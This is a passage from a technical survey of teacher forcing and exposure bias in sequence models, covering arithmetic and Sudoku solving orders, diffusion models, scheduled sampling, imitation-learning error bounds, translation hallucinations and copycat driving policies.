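*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes this diagnosis and argues that the long distances come from writing the problem on one line. If the digit products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step depends only on its neighbours, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. But that design builds the structure of long multiplication into the network, so we can infer little from it about what a general-purpose model will learn from examples.

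A good digit order also doesn't guarantee that a model learns a general method. Lee and colleagues' models did badly on numbers longer than those in training, and they struggled with a length that was left out of the training data. In another test, the digit 5 never appeared in the units place during training. On sums that did have a 5 there, the model trained in reversed order scored 66%, while the model trained in the usual order scored 76.7%.

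### Which of these shortcuts need teacher forcing

| Shortcut | Information it uses | Needs teacher forcing? |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the first digits of a product from the first digits of the factors | the question | No |
| Check only the next column for a carry | the question | No |
| Reuse chains of steps that are common in training | the question | No |
| Fill in a column that adds up to 9 from the answer digit before it | earlier answer digits | Yes |
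| Infer the last digit of a reversed product from the digit before it | earlier answer digits | Yes |

The carry rule also fails in distribution, though only on a few percent of ordinary three-digit sums. The experiments on addition and multiplication give better evidence for the shortcuts that don't need teacher forcing. Nobody in these studies showed directly that a model used either of the two shortcuts that do need it.

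### Sudoku in a solver's order

A Sudoku solver has to fill a 9 × 9 grid so that every row, column and 3 × 3 box contains the digits 1 to 9. Unlike addition, Sudoku has no single order of filling cells that suits every problem, because the easiest cell to fill differs from puzzle to puzzle. If the training answers always run from top left to bottom right, the first blank cell may depend on many cells that come later.

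Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, trained a 42-million-parameter transformer on 1.8 million puzzles. The model wrote each cell as a row, a column and a value, so it could fill the grid in any order. To find a good order, they ran a conventional program that applies seven common human strategies and recorded which cell it filled at each step. The percentages of correct answers on new puzzles were:

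| Order of the training answers | Cells | Whole puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Random | about 52 | about 1 |
| Top left to bottom right | 58.6 | 7.2 |
| Solver's order | 94.2 | 87.2 |
| Solver's order, with beam search | 98.0 | 94.2 |

Beam search keeps several partial answers, here five, and outputs the most probable one at the end. The first three rows use the same network and next-token loss, so the difference comes from the order of the answer. Training in the solver's order taught the model which cell to fill next as well as what to write in it.

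To separate these two skills, the researchers told the model at each step which cell the solver would fill next and asked only for its value. Accuracy per cell rose to 99.0% for the model trained in the solver's order, so most of its errors without this help had come from choosing the wrong cell. The model trained in random order improved only from about 52% to 54.6%. It had not learned to fill even the easy cells reliably, perhaps because so much of its training consisted of cells that could not yet be solved without a long chain of deductions.

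Shah and colleagues contrast this result with the view that next-token prediction is a flawed objective for search. The result shows that teacher forcing can teach a model to work through a Sudoku on its own. But the model needed a program that could already solve the puzzles, and the researchers excluded every puzzle that would have required guessing. The solver's order helps for much the same reason as the reversed path in the graph puzzle, since it puts each token after the ones it depends on.

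Later work partly lifted the restriction on guessing. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) trained a next-token transformer on the steps of a solver that guesses when it gets stuck and backs up after a contradiction. The model solved 97.5% of 150,000 new puzzles.

### Models that choose their own order

Masked diffusion models don't need to generate an answer in a fixed order. During training, the model receives an answer with randomly chosen tokens hidden and predicts them from the visible ones on either side. To generate an answer, it starts with every token hidden and fills them in over a series of steps.

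Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, show that this amounts to averaging the next-token loss over every possible order. If π is an order and π(i) is the position that comes i-th in it, then

Loss = −average over all π of Σᵢ log P(r at π(i) | p, r at π(1) … π(i−1))

Ordinary teacher forcing uses one of these orders. Diffusion training also shows the model correct tokens, so it leaves a mismatch between training and generation. But the model can't always predict a token from the same neighbour, so diffusion training restores easier subtasks, just as hiding answer nodes did in the graph puzzle. Teacherless training is the extreme case because it hides every token.

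Ye, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Autoregression*, tested the idea on a path-finding task designed so that reversing the answer would not solve it. With 50,000 examples, a six-million-parameter diffusion model reached perfect accuracy at every lookahead distance. Next-token models of the same size solved only the cases that needed almost no lookahead, and enlarging them to 1.5 billion parameters did not solve the rest. A fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter LLaMA did solve them, so a large pretrained model could learn the task with teacher forcing.

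On Sudoku, a diffusion model with 6 million parameters solved all 1,000 test puzzles. A next-token model solved 20.7%, and LLaMA with 13 billion parameters solved 32.9%. On Countdown with four numbers, a diffusion model with 85 million parameters scored 91.5%, compared with 45.8% for a next-token model of the same size.

The errors on Countdown show how a bad early choice leads to a false final equation. When asked to make 87 from 16, 4, 40 and 51, the next-token model wrote 51 − 40 = 11, then 16 × 4 = 64, then 11 + 64 = 87, although 11 + 64 is 75. Arithmetic errors appeared in 0.2% of the model's first equations and 48.9% of its third equations.

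Every training solution ends with the target, so copying the target from the question works when the earlier steps are right, as they always are under teacher forcing. The false final sum therefore looks like exposure bias, but the poor choice of numbers in the first equation doesn't, because the model makes that choice from a correct input.

The perfect Sudoku score partly reflects easy puzzles. Kim and colleagues ran a diffusion model of the same size on Shah and colleagues' puzzles, using the same rule for choosing cells, and it solved only 18.5%. They also tried other rules and a harder set of puzzles that the seven strategies can't solve. In percent of puzzles solved:

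| Model | Parameters | Which cell it fills next | Standard puzzles | Hard puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 42 million | learned from the solver | 87.2 | 32.6 |
| Diffusion | 6 million | random | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Diffusion | 6 million | highest probability | 18.5 | 9.4 |
| Diffusion | 6 million | largest margin | 89.5 | 49.9 |

The margin is the difference in probability between a cell's two most likely digits. Suppose the model gives one cell a 50% chance of being 3 and a 49% chance of being 7, and gives another a 45% chance of being 5 and at most a 10% chance of being any other digit. The highest-probability rule fills the first cell, even though 3 and 7 are almost equally likely, while the margin rule fills the second.

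All three diffusion results come from models trained the same way, so the generation order accounts for the difference between 6.9% and 89.5%. The comparison with the next-token model is closer than the paper suggests. With beam search, Shah and colleagues' next-token model solved 94.2% of the standard puzzles, more than the diffusion model did, but it has seven times as many parameters and beam search takes more computation.

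Newer diffusion models have widened the gap on hard puzzles. *Hierarchical Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports 94.2% on the standard set and 72.4% on the hard one, again with six million parameters, for a model that uses continuous values instead of masks. Other researchers train a small additional network to choose the order. In *Scheduling Thoughts* (2026), which used a billion-parameter diffusion model, a learned order beat one based on human solving logic by a wide margin on Sudoku. *Adaptive Order Policies for Masked Diffusion* (2026) found that learned orders also beat hand-designed rules on 3-SAT.

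These comparisons don't isolate the effect of teacher forcing. Diffusion models process the whole grid at once, train on many orders and can leave difficult cells until later, and any of these could help. Shah and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about the effect of order because it changed only the order.

Training on every order also makes a model learn harder problems. Kim and colleagues proved, assuming a conjecture from statistical physics, that some of these problems are intractable even when the same data is easy to learn in the right order. One example amounts to recovering the colours of a graph's nodes from a list of pairs that differ in colour. They also trained models to predict ordinary text in shuffled orders. These models fitted the text worse than left-to-right models did, but the gap shrank as the order got closer to left-to-right.

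The same trade-off appears in *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality*, where diffusion did better on Sudoku and path-finding but was less stable on a linear regression task with a strong natural order. According to *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), Dream 7B, a large diffusion language model, roughly matches the next-token model it started from on standard benchmarks and clearly outperforms it on planning tasks such as Sudoku and Countdown.

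## Translation, captioning and video: models that must continue from their own output

Some Countdown answers ended in false sums because the model had to continue from its own bad start after training only on good ones. Researchers had encountered this problem, called exposure bias, years earlier in systems that caption images, translate sentences and transcribe speech. A caption or translation can still be useful with one odd word in it, so it matters whether the model can continue sensibly after that word.

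### Scheduled sampling

The best-known remedy comes from Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*. The model trains on prefixes that mix correct tokens with its own. For each training sequence, the procedure goes through the positions in order:

1. The model predicts the next token from the prefix so far.
2. The loss depends on the correct token as usual, whatever the prefix contains.
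3. A biased coin decides what to add to the prefix. With probability ε it is the correct token, and otherwise it is a token that the model produced.

Training starts with ε close to 1, which is ordinary teacher forcing, because an untrained model's own tokens are nearly random. ε is then lowered on a schedule, which in the captioning experiment was ε = k / (k + exp(i/k)), where i counts training steps and k controls how fast ε falls. If k were 1,000, ε would fall to 0.5 after about 6,900 steps and to 0.04 after 10,000.

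Bengio and colleagues trained a recurrent network to caption 75,000 photographs and tested it on 5,000 others. They scored the captions with BLEU-4, which measures how many runs of up to four words a text shares with human-written references, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Tokens in the training prefix | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|
| Correct tokens only | 28.8 |
| Correct tokens mixed with the model's own | 30.6 |
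| Correct tokens mixed with random words | 29.2 |
| The model's own tokens only | 11.2 |

Scheduled sampling contributed to the team's winning entry in a 2015 captioning contest. Feeding the model random words instead gave about a fifth of the improvement, so some of the benefit may come from noise in the input rather than from practice at recovering from mistakes. Scheduled sampling also raised accuracy on a grammar-parsing task from 86.5 to 88.1, although Bengio and colleagues could not tell whether it had reduced exposure bias or just overfitting.

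*Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) points out that scheduled sampling must proceed one token at a time, because each choice in the prefix depends on the earlier ones. Bengio and colleagues saw no meaningful slowdown because they used recurrent networks, which process a sequence in order anyway. A transformer would lose the single parallel pass that makes teacher forcing fast.

### Huszár's objection

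The correct token in step 2 may no longer fit the prefix. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the training sentence is "I took a long walk". If the model has written "I took a walk", the next target is still the fifth word of the original, so training pushes the model to write "walk" twice.

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved for sequences of two tokens that unlimited data does not fix this. Suppose half the training sequences are AA and half are BB. Under teacher forcing, the model learns that the second token repeats the first.

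Now suppose the model's own sample always replaces the first token. The model draws A or B with equal probability, independently of the training sequence. When the sequence is BB and the model draws A, it has to predict B after A. Over many examples, the correct token after a drawn A is A half the time and B half the time. The prediction with the lowest loss therefore ignores the first token and gives A and B equal probability.

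With a mixture of correct and sampled tokens, the best prediction repeats the first token with probability ε + (1 − ε)/2. In percent, a fully trained model would then write:

| Share of correct first tokens (ε) | AA | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 50% | 37.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 0% | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

At the end of the schedule, the model produces all four pairs equally often, although two of them never occur in the data. Huszár concludes that scheduled sampling pushes a model towards learning which tokens are common at each position, regardless of what came before. Such a model may recover from mistakes more easily, but only because its earlier tokens no longer affect its later ones.

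Huszár guesses that the method still won a captioning contest because training stopped before the model reached this solution. The photograph probably helps too. If the input determined which of AA and BB to write, the model's own first token would usually match the training sequence, and the conflict would mostly disappear. Parsing is closer to that case, because most sentences have only one correct parse.

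Huszár also doubted that training on correct prefixes was the underlying cause of the problem. The usual training loss heavily penalises a model for giving low probability to a sequence in the data, but penalises it much less for giving some probability to sequences that never occur. A model too simple to fit the data exactly will therefore sometimes produce nonsense, with or without exposure bias. Huszár suggested a form of adversarial training instead, in which a second network tries to distinguish the model's output from real data.

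### Scoring the whole sequence

Ranzato and colleagues replaced word-by-word targets with sequence-level training. The model writes a complete answer, a metric such as BLEU scores it, and the REINFORCE algorithm adjusts the probability of the words the model chose. The adjustment is proportional to r − r̄, where r is the score and r̄ is an estimate of the average score. If a translation scores 0.35 when the estimate is 0.30, REINFORCE makes each of its words a little more likely in that context.

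REINFORCE cannot work from a random start. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible twenty-word sentences, and almost none of them would get a useful score. The MIXER method therefore begins with teacher forcing. It then applies REINFORCE to the last two or three words of each sequence and keeps teacher forcing for the rest. In stages, it extends the REINFORCE part backward until it covers the whole sequence.

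These are the scores when each model simply picks its most probable word at every step. ROUGE-2 is another overlap measure, based on how many of the reference's word pairs appear in the output:

| Task | Metric | Teacher forcing | Scheduled sampling | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing headlines | ROUGE-2 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 16.2 |
| German to English | BLEU-4 | 17.7 | 20.1 | 20.7 |
| Captioning | BLEU-4 | 27.8 | 28.2 | 29.2 |

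MIXER both trains a model on its own output and optimises the test metric. Results on headline generation help to separate the two effects. A model trained to maximise ROUGE scored only 5.8 on BLEU, compared with 8.2 for the teacher-forced model, so much of the improvement was specific to the metric. But a model trained to maximise BLEU scored 15.1 on ROUGE, about two points above teacher forcing, so the benefit did not come only from optimising the test metric.

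### Errors that grow with the square of the length

Robotics researchers had a theory of the problem before language researchers did. In imitation learning, a system learns to act by copying an expert, for instance by predicting how a human driver steers in a racing game. The simplest version, behavior cloning, trains the system on recorded states and actions. It resembles teacher forcing because every training state follows from the expert's earlier actions.

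Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. If a learner errs with probability ε in the states that the expert visits, then over T steps

cost of the learner ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

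One factor of T arises because the learner can make its first mistake at any of T steps. The other arises because that mistake may lead to states the expert never visited, where the learner has no training and may get every remaining step wrong.

In the worst case, a learner with an error rate of 0.1% per step would never recover from its first mistake. It would average about 4.9 mistakes over 100 steps and about 19 over 200, nearly four times as many. If it recovered at once, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2. The compounding-error formula (1 − ε)ᴸ gives the chance of making no mistakes, which is the same whether or not the learner can recover.

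DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, gives the learner training in the states that it reaches by itself:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states, and add the answers to the data.
4. Train a new policy on all the data so far, and repeat.

After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can get a car back on the road within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If one wrong action ruins the whole task, u can be as large as T and the advantage over behavior cloning disappears. Here ε is the error rate over all the states collected, including the strange ones, so it may be higher than for behavior cloning.

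Scheduled sampling lacks step 3. An expert could say how best to continue after "I took a walk", but scheduled sampling supplies the next word of a different sentence. Ranzato and colleagues noted that there was generally no way to compute the best next word after an arbitrary prefix. A stronger language model can now act as the expert, which is the idea behind on-policy distillation.

### When copying an expert is enough

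Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that the square is avoidable without DAgger. Their main result assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same state, that some setting of the model reproduces the expert exactly, and that the model uses the same weights at every step, as a transformer does. Training must use the logarithmic loss, as language models do. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

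shortfall ≤ 8R · log(2|Π| / δ) / n

Here n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| the number of candidate policies and R the highest possible total reward. If every step can earn a point, R equals the length, so the shortfall grows linearly with length. If R is fixed, for example because only the final result counts, the formula does not depend on length.

The proof uses the fact that logarithmic loss, summed over a sequence, measures how well the learner predicts the whole sequence. Enough demonstrations therefore limit the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in the sequence, regardless of its length. A departure can cause errors in at most T steps, so the bound on total errors grows only in proportion to T. The older T²ε bound still holds, but the error rate per step, ε, is now much smaller. For example, if the learner has a 1% chance of departing anywhere in 200 steps,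 ε is about 0.005% and T²ε is 2.

In two of Foster and colleagues' experiments, one with a simulated walking figure and one with an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with length. It did grow for a transformer that had to close a string of brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute that growth to the task, since longer strings need a more complex expert.

Human writers don't always choose the same next word. When experts vary in this way and every step counts, the number of demonstrations needed may again grow with the square of the length. This holds for every method, including DAgger, so the problem is not specific to training on correct prefixes.

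The assumption that the model can reproduce the expert exactly matters more. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied models that cannot do this. They measured error as a squared distance between the model's distribution over sequences and the true one. If the best available model has an error of ε², next-token training can settle on one whose error is on the order of ε² times the sequence length. An unavoidable error of 0.001 could become about 0.2 over 200 tokens.

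Changing the loss for each token does not remove this growth in the worst case, and neither do the step-by-step losses of methods like DAgger. Rohatgi and colleagues show that another estimator would avoid the growth but requires an impractical amount of computation. They also prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can avoid it entirely, even for a simple class of linear models.

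Exposure bias should therefore matter most when a model is too small for its data, for instance when developers train a small model to copy a large one. Neither theory covers the failure on path-star graphs, where the difficulty was finding a solution by training.

### Translations unrelated to the source

In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) trained German-to-English transformers on medical texts, then tested them on medical texts and on texts from computing, law, the Koran and film subtitles. Human judges counted hallucinations, meaning translations that were at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. One model translated "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") as "Do not pass it." It translated a line from the Koran about people who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines."

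The researchers then continued training with minimum risk training, a sequence-level method. The model samples four translations of each sentence and shifts probability towards those with better BLEU scores. They tried this with and without label smoothing, which discourages a model from putting all its probability on one token:

| Training | Hallucinations outside medicine | BLEU outside medicine | BLEU on medical texts |
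|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 35% | 9.7 | 58.3 |
| Then minimum risk training | 29% | 10.2 | 58.4 |
| Teacher forcing with label smoothing | 33% | 11.2 | 58.9 |
| Then minimum risk training | 26% | 12.0 | 58.8 |

Only 1% to 2% of the teacher-forced models' medical translations were hallucinations. The extra training left scores on this familiar text almost unchanged, so testing on it alone would have made exposure bias look harmless. Outside medicine, the training removed about a fifth of the hallucinations, and Wang and Sennrich conclude that exposure bias is partly to blame. But their method, like MIXER, also optimises the sentence-level score, so exposure bias may not account for the full reduction.

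A second test shows more directly what went wrong. The researchers gave the model non-medical source sentences, each paired with an unrelated sentence from the medical test set as its translation, and measured the probability of every word. The model gave the true translation a clearly higher probability only for the first few words, and after that the two were about equally probable. Once a translation begins "Do not drive or use", the earlier English words make "machines" likely, and the German source apparently has little influence.

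This also explains why a wider search made the translations worse. Beam search with 50 candidates produced more hallucinations than taking the single most probable word each time, 39% against 27% for the model with label smoothing. A larger beam is more likely to keep an unrelated sentence through its improbable opening, after which the model no longer gives its words low probability. Minimum risk training reduced the effect but did not remove it.

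### Language models that recover

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, came to nearly the opposite view. They trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia text and had it continue both prefixes from real articles and prefixes it had generated itself. If exposure bias were serious, the real prefixes should lead to better continuations, and the advantage should grow with prefix length.

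They divided the score after a real prefix by the score after a prefix the model generated, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. For BLEU, the ratio stayed between 0.998 and 1.003 for prefixes of 20 to 60 words, with no clear trend. Four other measures of quality and variety gave ratios of at most 1.008. When they compared real prefixes with shuffled versions of them, the ratio rose from 1.06 to 1.10, so the test could detect a badly damaged prefix.

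Even after 120 shuffled words, the model soon returned to reasonable sentences. He et al. call this self-recovery, and it is evidence against the worst case in Ross and Bagnell's bound, where one mistake ruins everything after it.

But these measures test whether the text resembles Wikipedia, and are a poor guide to whether it is true or fits what came before. In one sample about the Australian air force officer Frank Headlam, the model continued its own text by saying that he flew "Mitsubishi A6M Zero fighters", a Japanese aircraft. The sentence is fluent, and overlap scores can't be used to penalise the claim.

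*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) used the imitation-learning framework and concluded that errors do accumulate and lower the quality of generated text. It also found that perplexity, which researchers normally calculate on correct prefixes, doesn't capture this accumulation.

The findings conflict less than the conclusions do. An open-ended article can go in many directions, so a model that drifts off topic can still write a good paragraph about something else. A translation has to match one source sentence, so a fluent continuation of a wrong start is still wrong. He et al. also tested on the same kind of text the model had trained on, where Wang and Sennrich found few hallucinations too.

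### Images and video

Image and video generators have made the problem relevant again, because each step of their output is large and later steps build on it directly. Some image models first produce a tiny, coarse version of the picture, then progressively larger versions up to full resolution. Under teacher forcing, each stage receives the correct coarser version.

Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Training Dynamics in Scale-wise Autoregressive Generation*, found that the later stages of a scale-wise image model mostly learn to sharpen the picture. In training, they receive a correct coarse picture that already contains the layout, so they can reach a low loss by adding detail. When the model generates on its own and the first stage goes wrong, the later stages amplify the error, and the picture can collapse. Training the coarse stages with a different method did not solve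 this. It lowered their error score from 27 to 22, but the finished images' score worsened from 3.05 to 5.02.

The proposed remedy is a short round of further training in which the model makes a teacher-forced pass and then a second pass on its own predictions. An added loss keeps the two results consistent, so the model doesn't have to match the original picture exactly from a prefix that no longer fits it. This lowered the error score by 5.2%, 2.5% and 3.1% for models with 300 million, 600 million and one billion parameters, using about 5.5% as much compute as the original training. These modest gains suggest that most of the remaining error has other causes.

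*Decoupled Self-Forcing Distillation for Streaming Talking Head Generation* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Self-Forcing as the standard remedy for video. During training, the model generates a stretch of video from its own earlier frames. A frozen teacher model, which processes the whole clip at once, then provides a target for the distribution of the results, so the model doesn't have to match a correct frame at each moment.

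An and colleagues' own system animates a face from speech, and part of its training is close to scheduled sampling. The probability that the model's prediction replaces the true motion rises from 0 to 1. They found that matching the recorded motion frame by frame under these conditions reduces the amount and variety of movement. If a speaker might turn left or right, the prediction with the lowest squared error is to stay still. Huszár found much the same difficulty with AA and BB. An and colleagues address it partly as Huszár had suggested, with a second network that judges whether a whole sequence looks real.

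Exposure bias is only one reason long videos deteriorate. *The Past Frames the Future* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in video generation, also lists random variation between segments and the limited number of past frames a model can use. If a character leaves the picture for a minute, the model may no longer have any record of the character's face, however it was trained.

### How a shortcut makes a wrong prefix more costly

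The damage from a wrong prefix depends on how much the model relies on it, and a shortcut can make the model rely on it far too much. The clearest numbers come from the speech experiment of Bengio and colleagues. Their network had to label the sound in each short frame of a recording, using the audio and its previous label. These are the percentages of frames it labelled wrongly:

| Previous labels in training | Tested with correct previous labels | Tested with its own labels |
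|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 15.0 | 46.0 |
| Mostly correct at first, half at the end | 19.8 | 42.0 |
| Mostly its own, then only its own | 34.3 | 34.5 |
| Always its own | 34.6 | 35.8 |

The teacher-forced network did best when it was given the correct previous labels and worst when it had to use its own predictions. The two columns come from different sets of recordings, and the second also uses beam search, but the pattern is too large for those differences to explain. A sound usually lasts several frames, so repeating the previous label is often right. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the teacher-forced network relied too much on the labels and too little on the audio.

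Repeating the last label is a Clever Hans cheat. The medical translator's reliance on its own English words and the sharpening that image models learn are similar. On path-star graphs, the same kind of reliance only carried an error forward, because the model had already guessed the first node.

Training on the model's own output weakens such a shortcut by making the prefix less reliable. Whether this helps depends on how much the model's other input determines the output. In speech recognition, the audio largely determines the labels, so a network can do well while mostly ignoring its earlier output. A photograph can be captioned in many ways, so a captioning model has to take into account which words it has already used. This is probably one reason why training only on the model's own tokens worked for speech but cut the captioning score from 28.8 to 11.2.

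## Driving policies that repeat their previous action

Driving policies can repeat their previous action, much as the speech network repeated its last label. Many developers train driving policies by behavior cloning, with recorded images and often the car's speed or recent path as input. Drivers rarely change what they are doing from one moment to the next, so a network can predict most actions by copying the previous one.

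Suppose a car is waiting at a red light that turns green in frame 4:

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | red | red | red | green | green | green |
| Expert | brake | brake | brake | drive | drive | drive |
| Copying policy, given the expert's past | brake | brake | brake | brake | drive | drive |
| Copying policy, given its own past | brake | brake | brake | brake | brake | brake |

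When the policy is given the expert's past actions, it is wrong only in frame 4. If the expert repeats the previous action in 95% of frames, a policy that copies that action is 95% accurate. A policy that ignored the past and chose the right action from the scene in 90% of frames would be less accurate, but it could start moving at a green light. Once the copying policy has stopped, it never starts again, because it keeps copying its own braking.

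A driving policy can repeat its previous action even if its input doesn't list past actions. Two successive images show whether the car is moving, and a speed reading shows it directly.

### More information, worse driving

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) described the general problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. In their example, the camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can fit the recordings by learning to brake when the light is on, but it fails on the road because the light stays off until the network brakes.

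The experiments used two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. Some policies received the ordinary input, and others also received the previous action, which appeared in the games as a number on the screen. Both groups predicted the expert's actions on held-out recordings almost perfectly. But when they performed the tasks themselves, the policies with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to match the others, or never matched them. In Pong, the extra input lowered both the prediction error and the game score.

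For realistic driving, de Haan and colleagues point to an earlier experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues in the video game GTA V. Two networks of the same design learned to drive from overhead images, and one of them also received the car's recent path:

| Input | Prediction error on recordings | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and recent path | 0.834 | 144.9 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
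| Images only | 0.989 | 269.0 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The collision counts varied too widely to mean much by themselves, but all three driving measures favour the network with less information.

### Measuring the copying

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) traced many cases of causal confusion to the previous action and called this the copycat problem. They expected this problem wherever an expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the input reveals past actions.

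They trained policies for six simulated robots, using joint positions from the last two frames. To measure copying, they fitted a small network to predict each action from the nine before it, first on the expert's movements and then on the policy's. The comparison can be written as a ratio:

copying ratio = prediction error on the expert's actions / prediction error on the policy's actions

A ratio above 1 means the policy's actions follow from its earlier ones more closely than the expert's do. The ratio was above 1 for all six robots and about 8 for Hopper, a one-legged robot. Policies with higher ratios tended to earn less reward, and some policies for a running robot never started to move. But a robot that has fallen over may also move repetitively, so the ratio alone doesn't show that copying caused the failures.

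The remedy they tried provides better evidence. An encoder compresses the two frames, and the policy chooses an action from the result. A separate network, the adversary, tries to recover the previous action from the same encoding, while the encoder learns to make that difficult. In simplified form, the encoder minimises

Loss = error in predicting aₜ − α × (adversary's error in recovering aₜ₋₁)

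where aₜ is the expert's current action and α sets the strength of the second term. The adversary also receives aₜ. When the expert simply keeps going, the two actions are nearly the same, and an encoder that hid everything about the previous one would lose the current one too. Giving aₜ to the adversary means that the encoder only has to hide what the current action doesn't already reveal. A further penalty limits how much information the encoding can hold.

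These are the average rewards for three of the robots:

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest frame only | 275 | 363 | −38 |
| Two frames | 293 | 592 | 820 |
| Two frames with the adversary and penalty | 1,086 | 1,296 | 1,250 |
| DAgger with 1,000 expert queries | 1,120 | 2,170 | 1,270 |
| Expert | 1,780 | 2,428 | 1,336 |

The second frame was useful even without the remedy, because a single frame doesn't show how fast the joints are moving. On Hopper, the adversary without the extra penalty increased the error on held-out expert actions more than tenfold but raised the reward from 293 to 683. Copying doesn't explain every failure. On a simulated humanoid, the full method scored only 671, compared with the expert's 4,963, and DAgger scored only 812 after 500,000 queries.

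### Cars that stay stopped

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) reported the green-light failure in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator. Their policy received one camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn left". In the recordings, a stopped car nearly always stays stopped in the next frame, so low speed predicts no acceleration. They called the resulting failure the inertia problem, and counted a run as an inertia failure if the car stood still with no throttle for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out.

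More data of the same kind could make this failure more common. In an empty, unfamiliar town with new weather, a policy trained on 10 hours of driving completed 91% of its routes and ran out of time on 4%. A policy trained on 100 hours completed 55% and ran out of time on 42%. In the same town with familiar weather, however, the larger dataset reduced timeouts from 13% to 8%. Results also varied a lot between training runs that differed only in their random seed.

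One way to reduce the reliance on the speed reading is to train the image-processing part of the network to predict the car's speed as well, so that it has to pick up visual cues such as free road and traffic lights. In the new town and weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% with no traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but some cars still got stuck.

A car can get stuck for reasons other than copying its past actions. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) examined cars that still failed to leave green lights after a similar remedy. In 56% of cases, the image features the network attended to most were closest to those from red-light scenes, so the network may have misread the light. Making a policy more likely to accelerate is also risky, because a wrong decision to speed up can cause a collision (*Causal Imitative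 Model for Autonomous Driving*, 2021).

### Comparison with the graph puzzle

Copying the last action is a shortcut much like the Clever Hans cheat on path-star graphs. The input includes the expert's past actions, which are enough to predict most of the targets, so those targets do little to teach the network what it needs to learn, which is to respond to the road.

A path-star model already fails at the first node, whereas a driving policy that copies its previous action does well on new recordings and fails mainly when it acts on its own history. Even a policy that has learned to start when the light changes can get stuck. If it misses the change, its next input shows a green light and a stationary car, which is rare in recordings of competent drivers. Exposure bias therefore contributes to the driving failure, although it did not contribute to the path-star failure.

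But a policy that only copies the previous action also makes some mistakes when the history is correct, as in frame 4 of the example. These mistakes are hard to see in an average over all frames. Scoring only the frames in which the expert's action changes would reveal them without letting the policy drive.

The right rule is also easier to learn in driving than in the path-star task. Path-star models stayed at chance when they had only the first node to learn from, while the GTA V network drove farther without the past path as an input than with it.

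### Remedies and how they work

The simplest remedy is to hide the history some of the time. *ChauffeurNet* (2018) warns that a network may learn to stop at a stop sign only if its recent path shows the car already slowing down. Its training therefore removed the past positions from half of the examples, leaving only the current position. The resulting policies stopped reliably at stop signs and red lights in simulation, but every policy compared used this remedy, so the comparison doesn't show how much it helped. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, randomly hiding the earlier frame gave worse results than ordinary two-frame training on five of six robots, probably because it also removed information about speed.

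*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) keeps the history but changes what the network must learn from it. A memory network predicts the change in the expert's action, aₜ − aₜ₋₁, from past frames. While the expert brakes steadily, the change is zero, whatever the brake pressure. When the expert starts to drive, the memory network must identify what in the scene led to the change. A second network combines this memory with the latest image to choose the action. The method beat earlier remedies in CARLA and on simulated robots that used camera images.

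DAgger's expert corrections add examples in which copying the previous action gives the wrong answer. If the policy keeps the car stopped at a green light, the expert labels the correct action "drive" even though the previous action was "brake".

De Haan and colleagues instead test which inputs matter. They train one network with random subsets of its inputs switched off, so that it can act on any subset. With the dashboard light and the view of the road as inputs, there are four subsets. They then run the network with different subsets and keep the one that earns the most reward. A policy that relied on the dashboard light would earn little reward and be rejected. On the control tasks, the search took only tens of trial runs.

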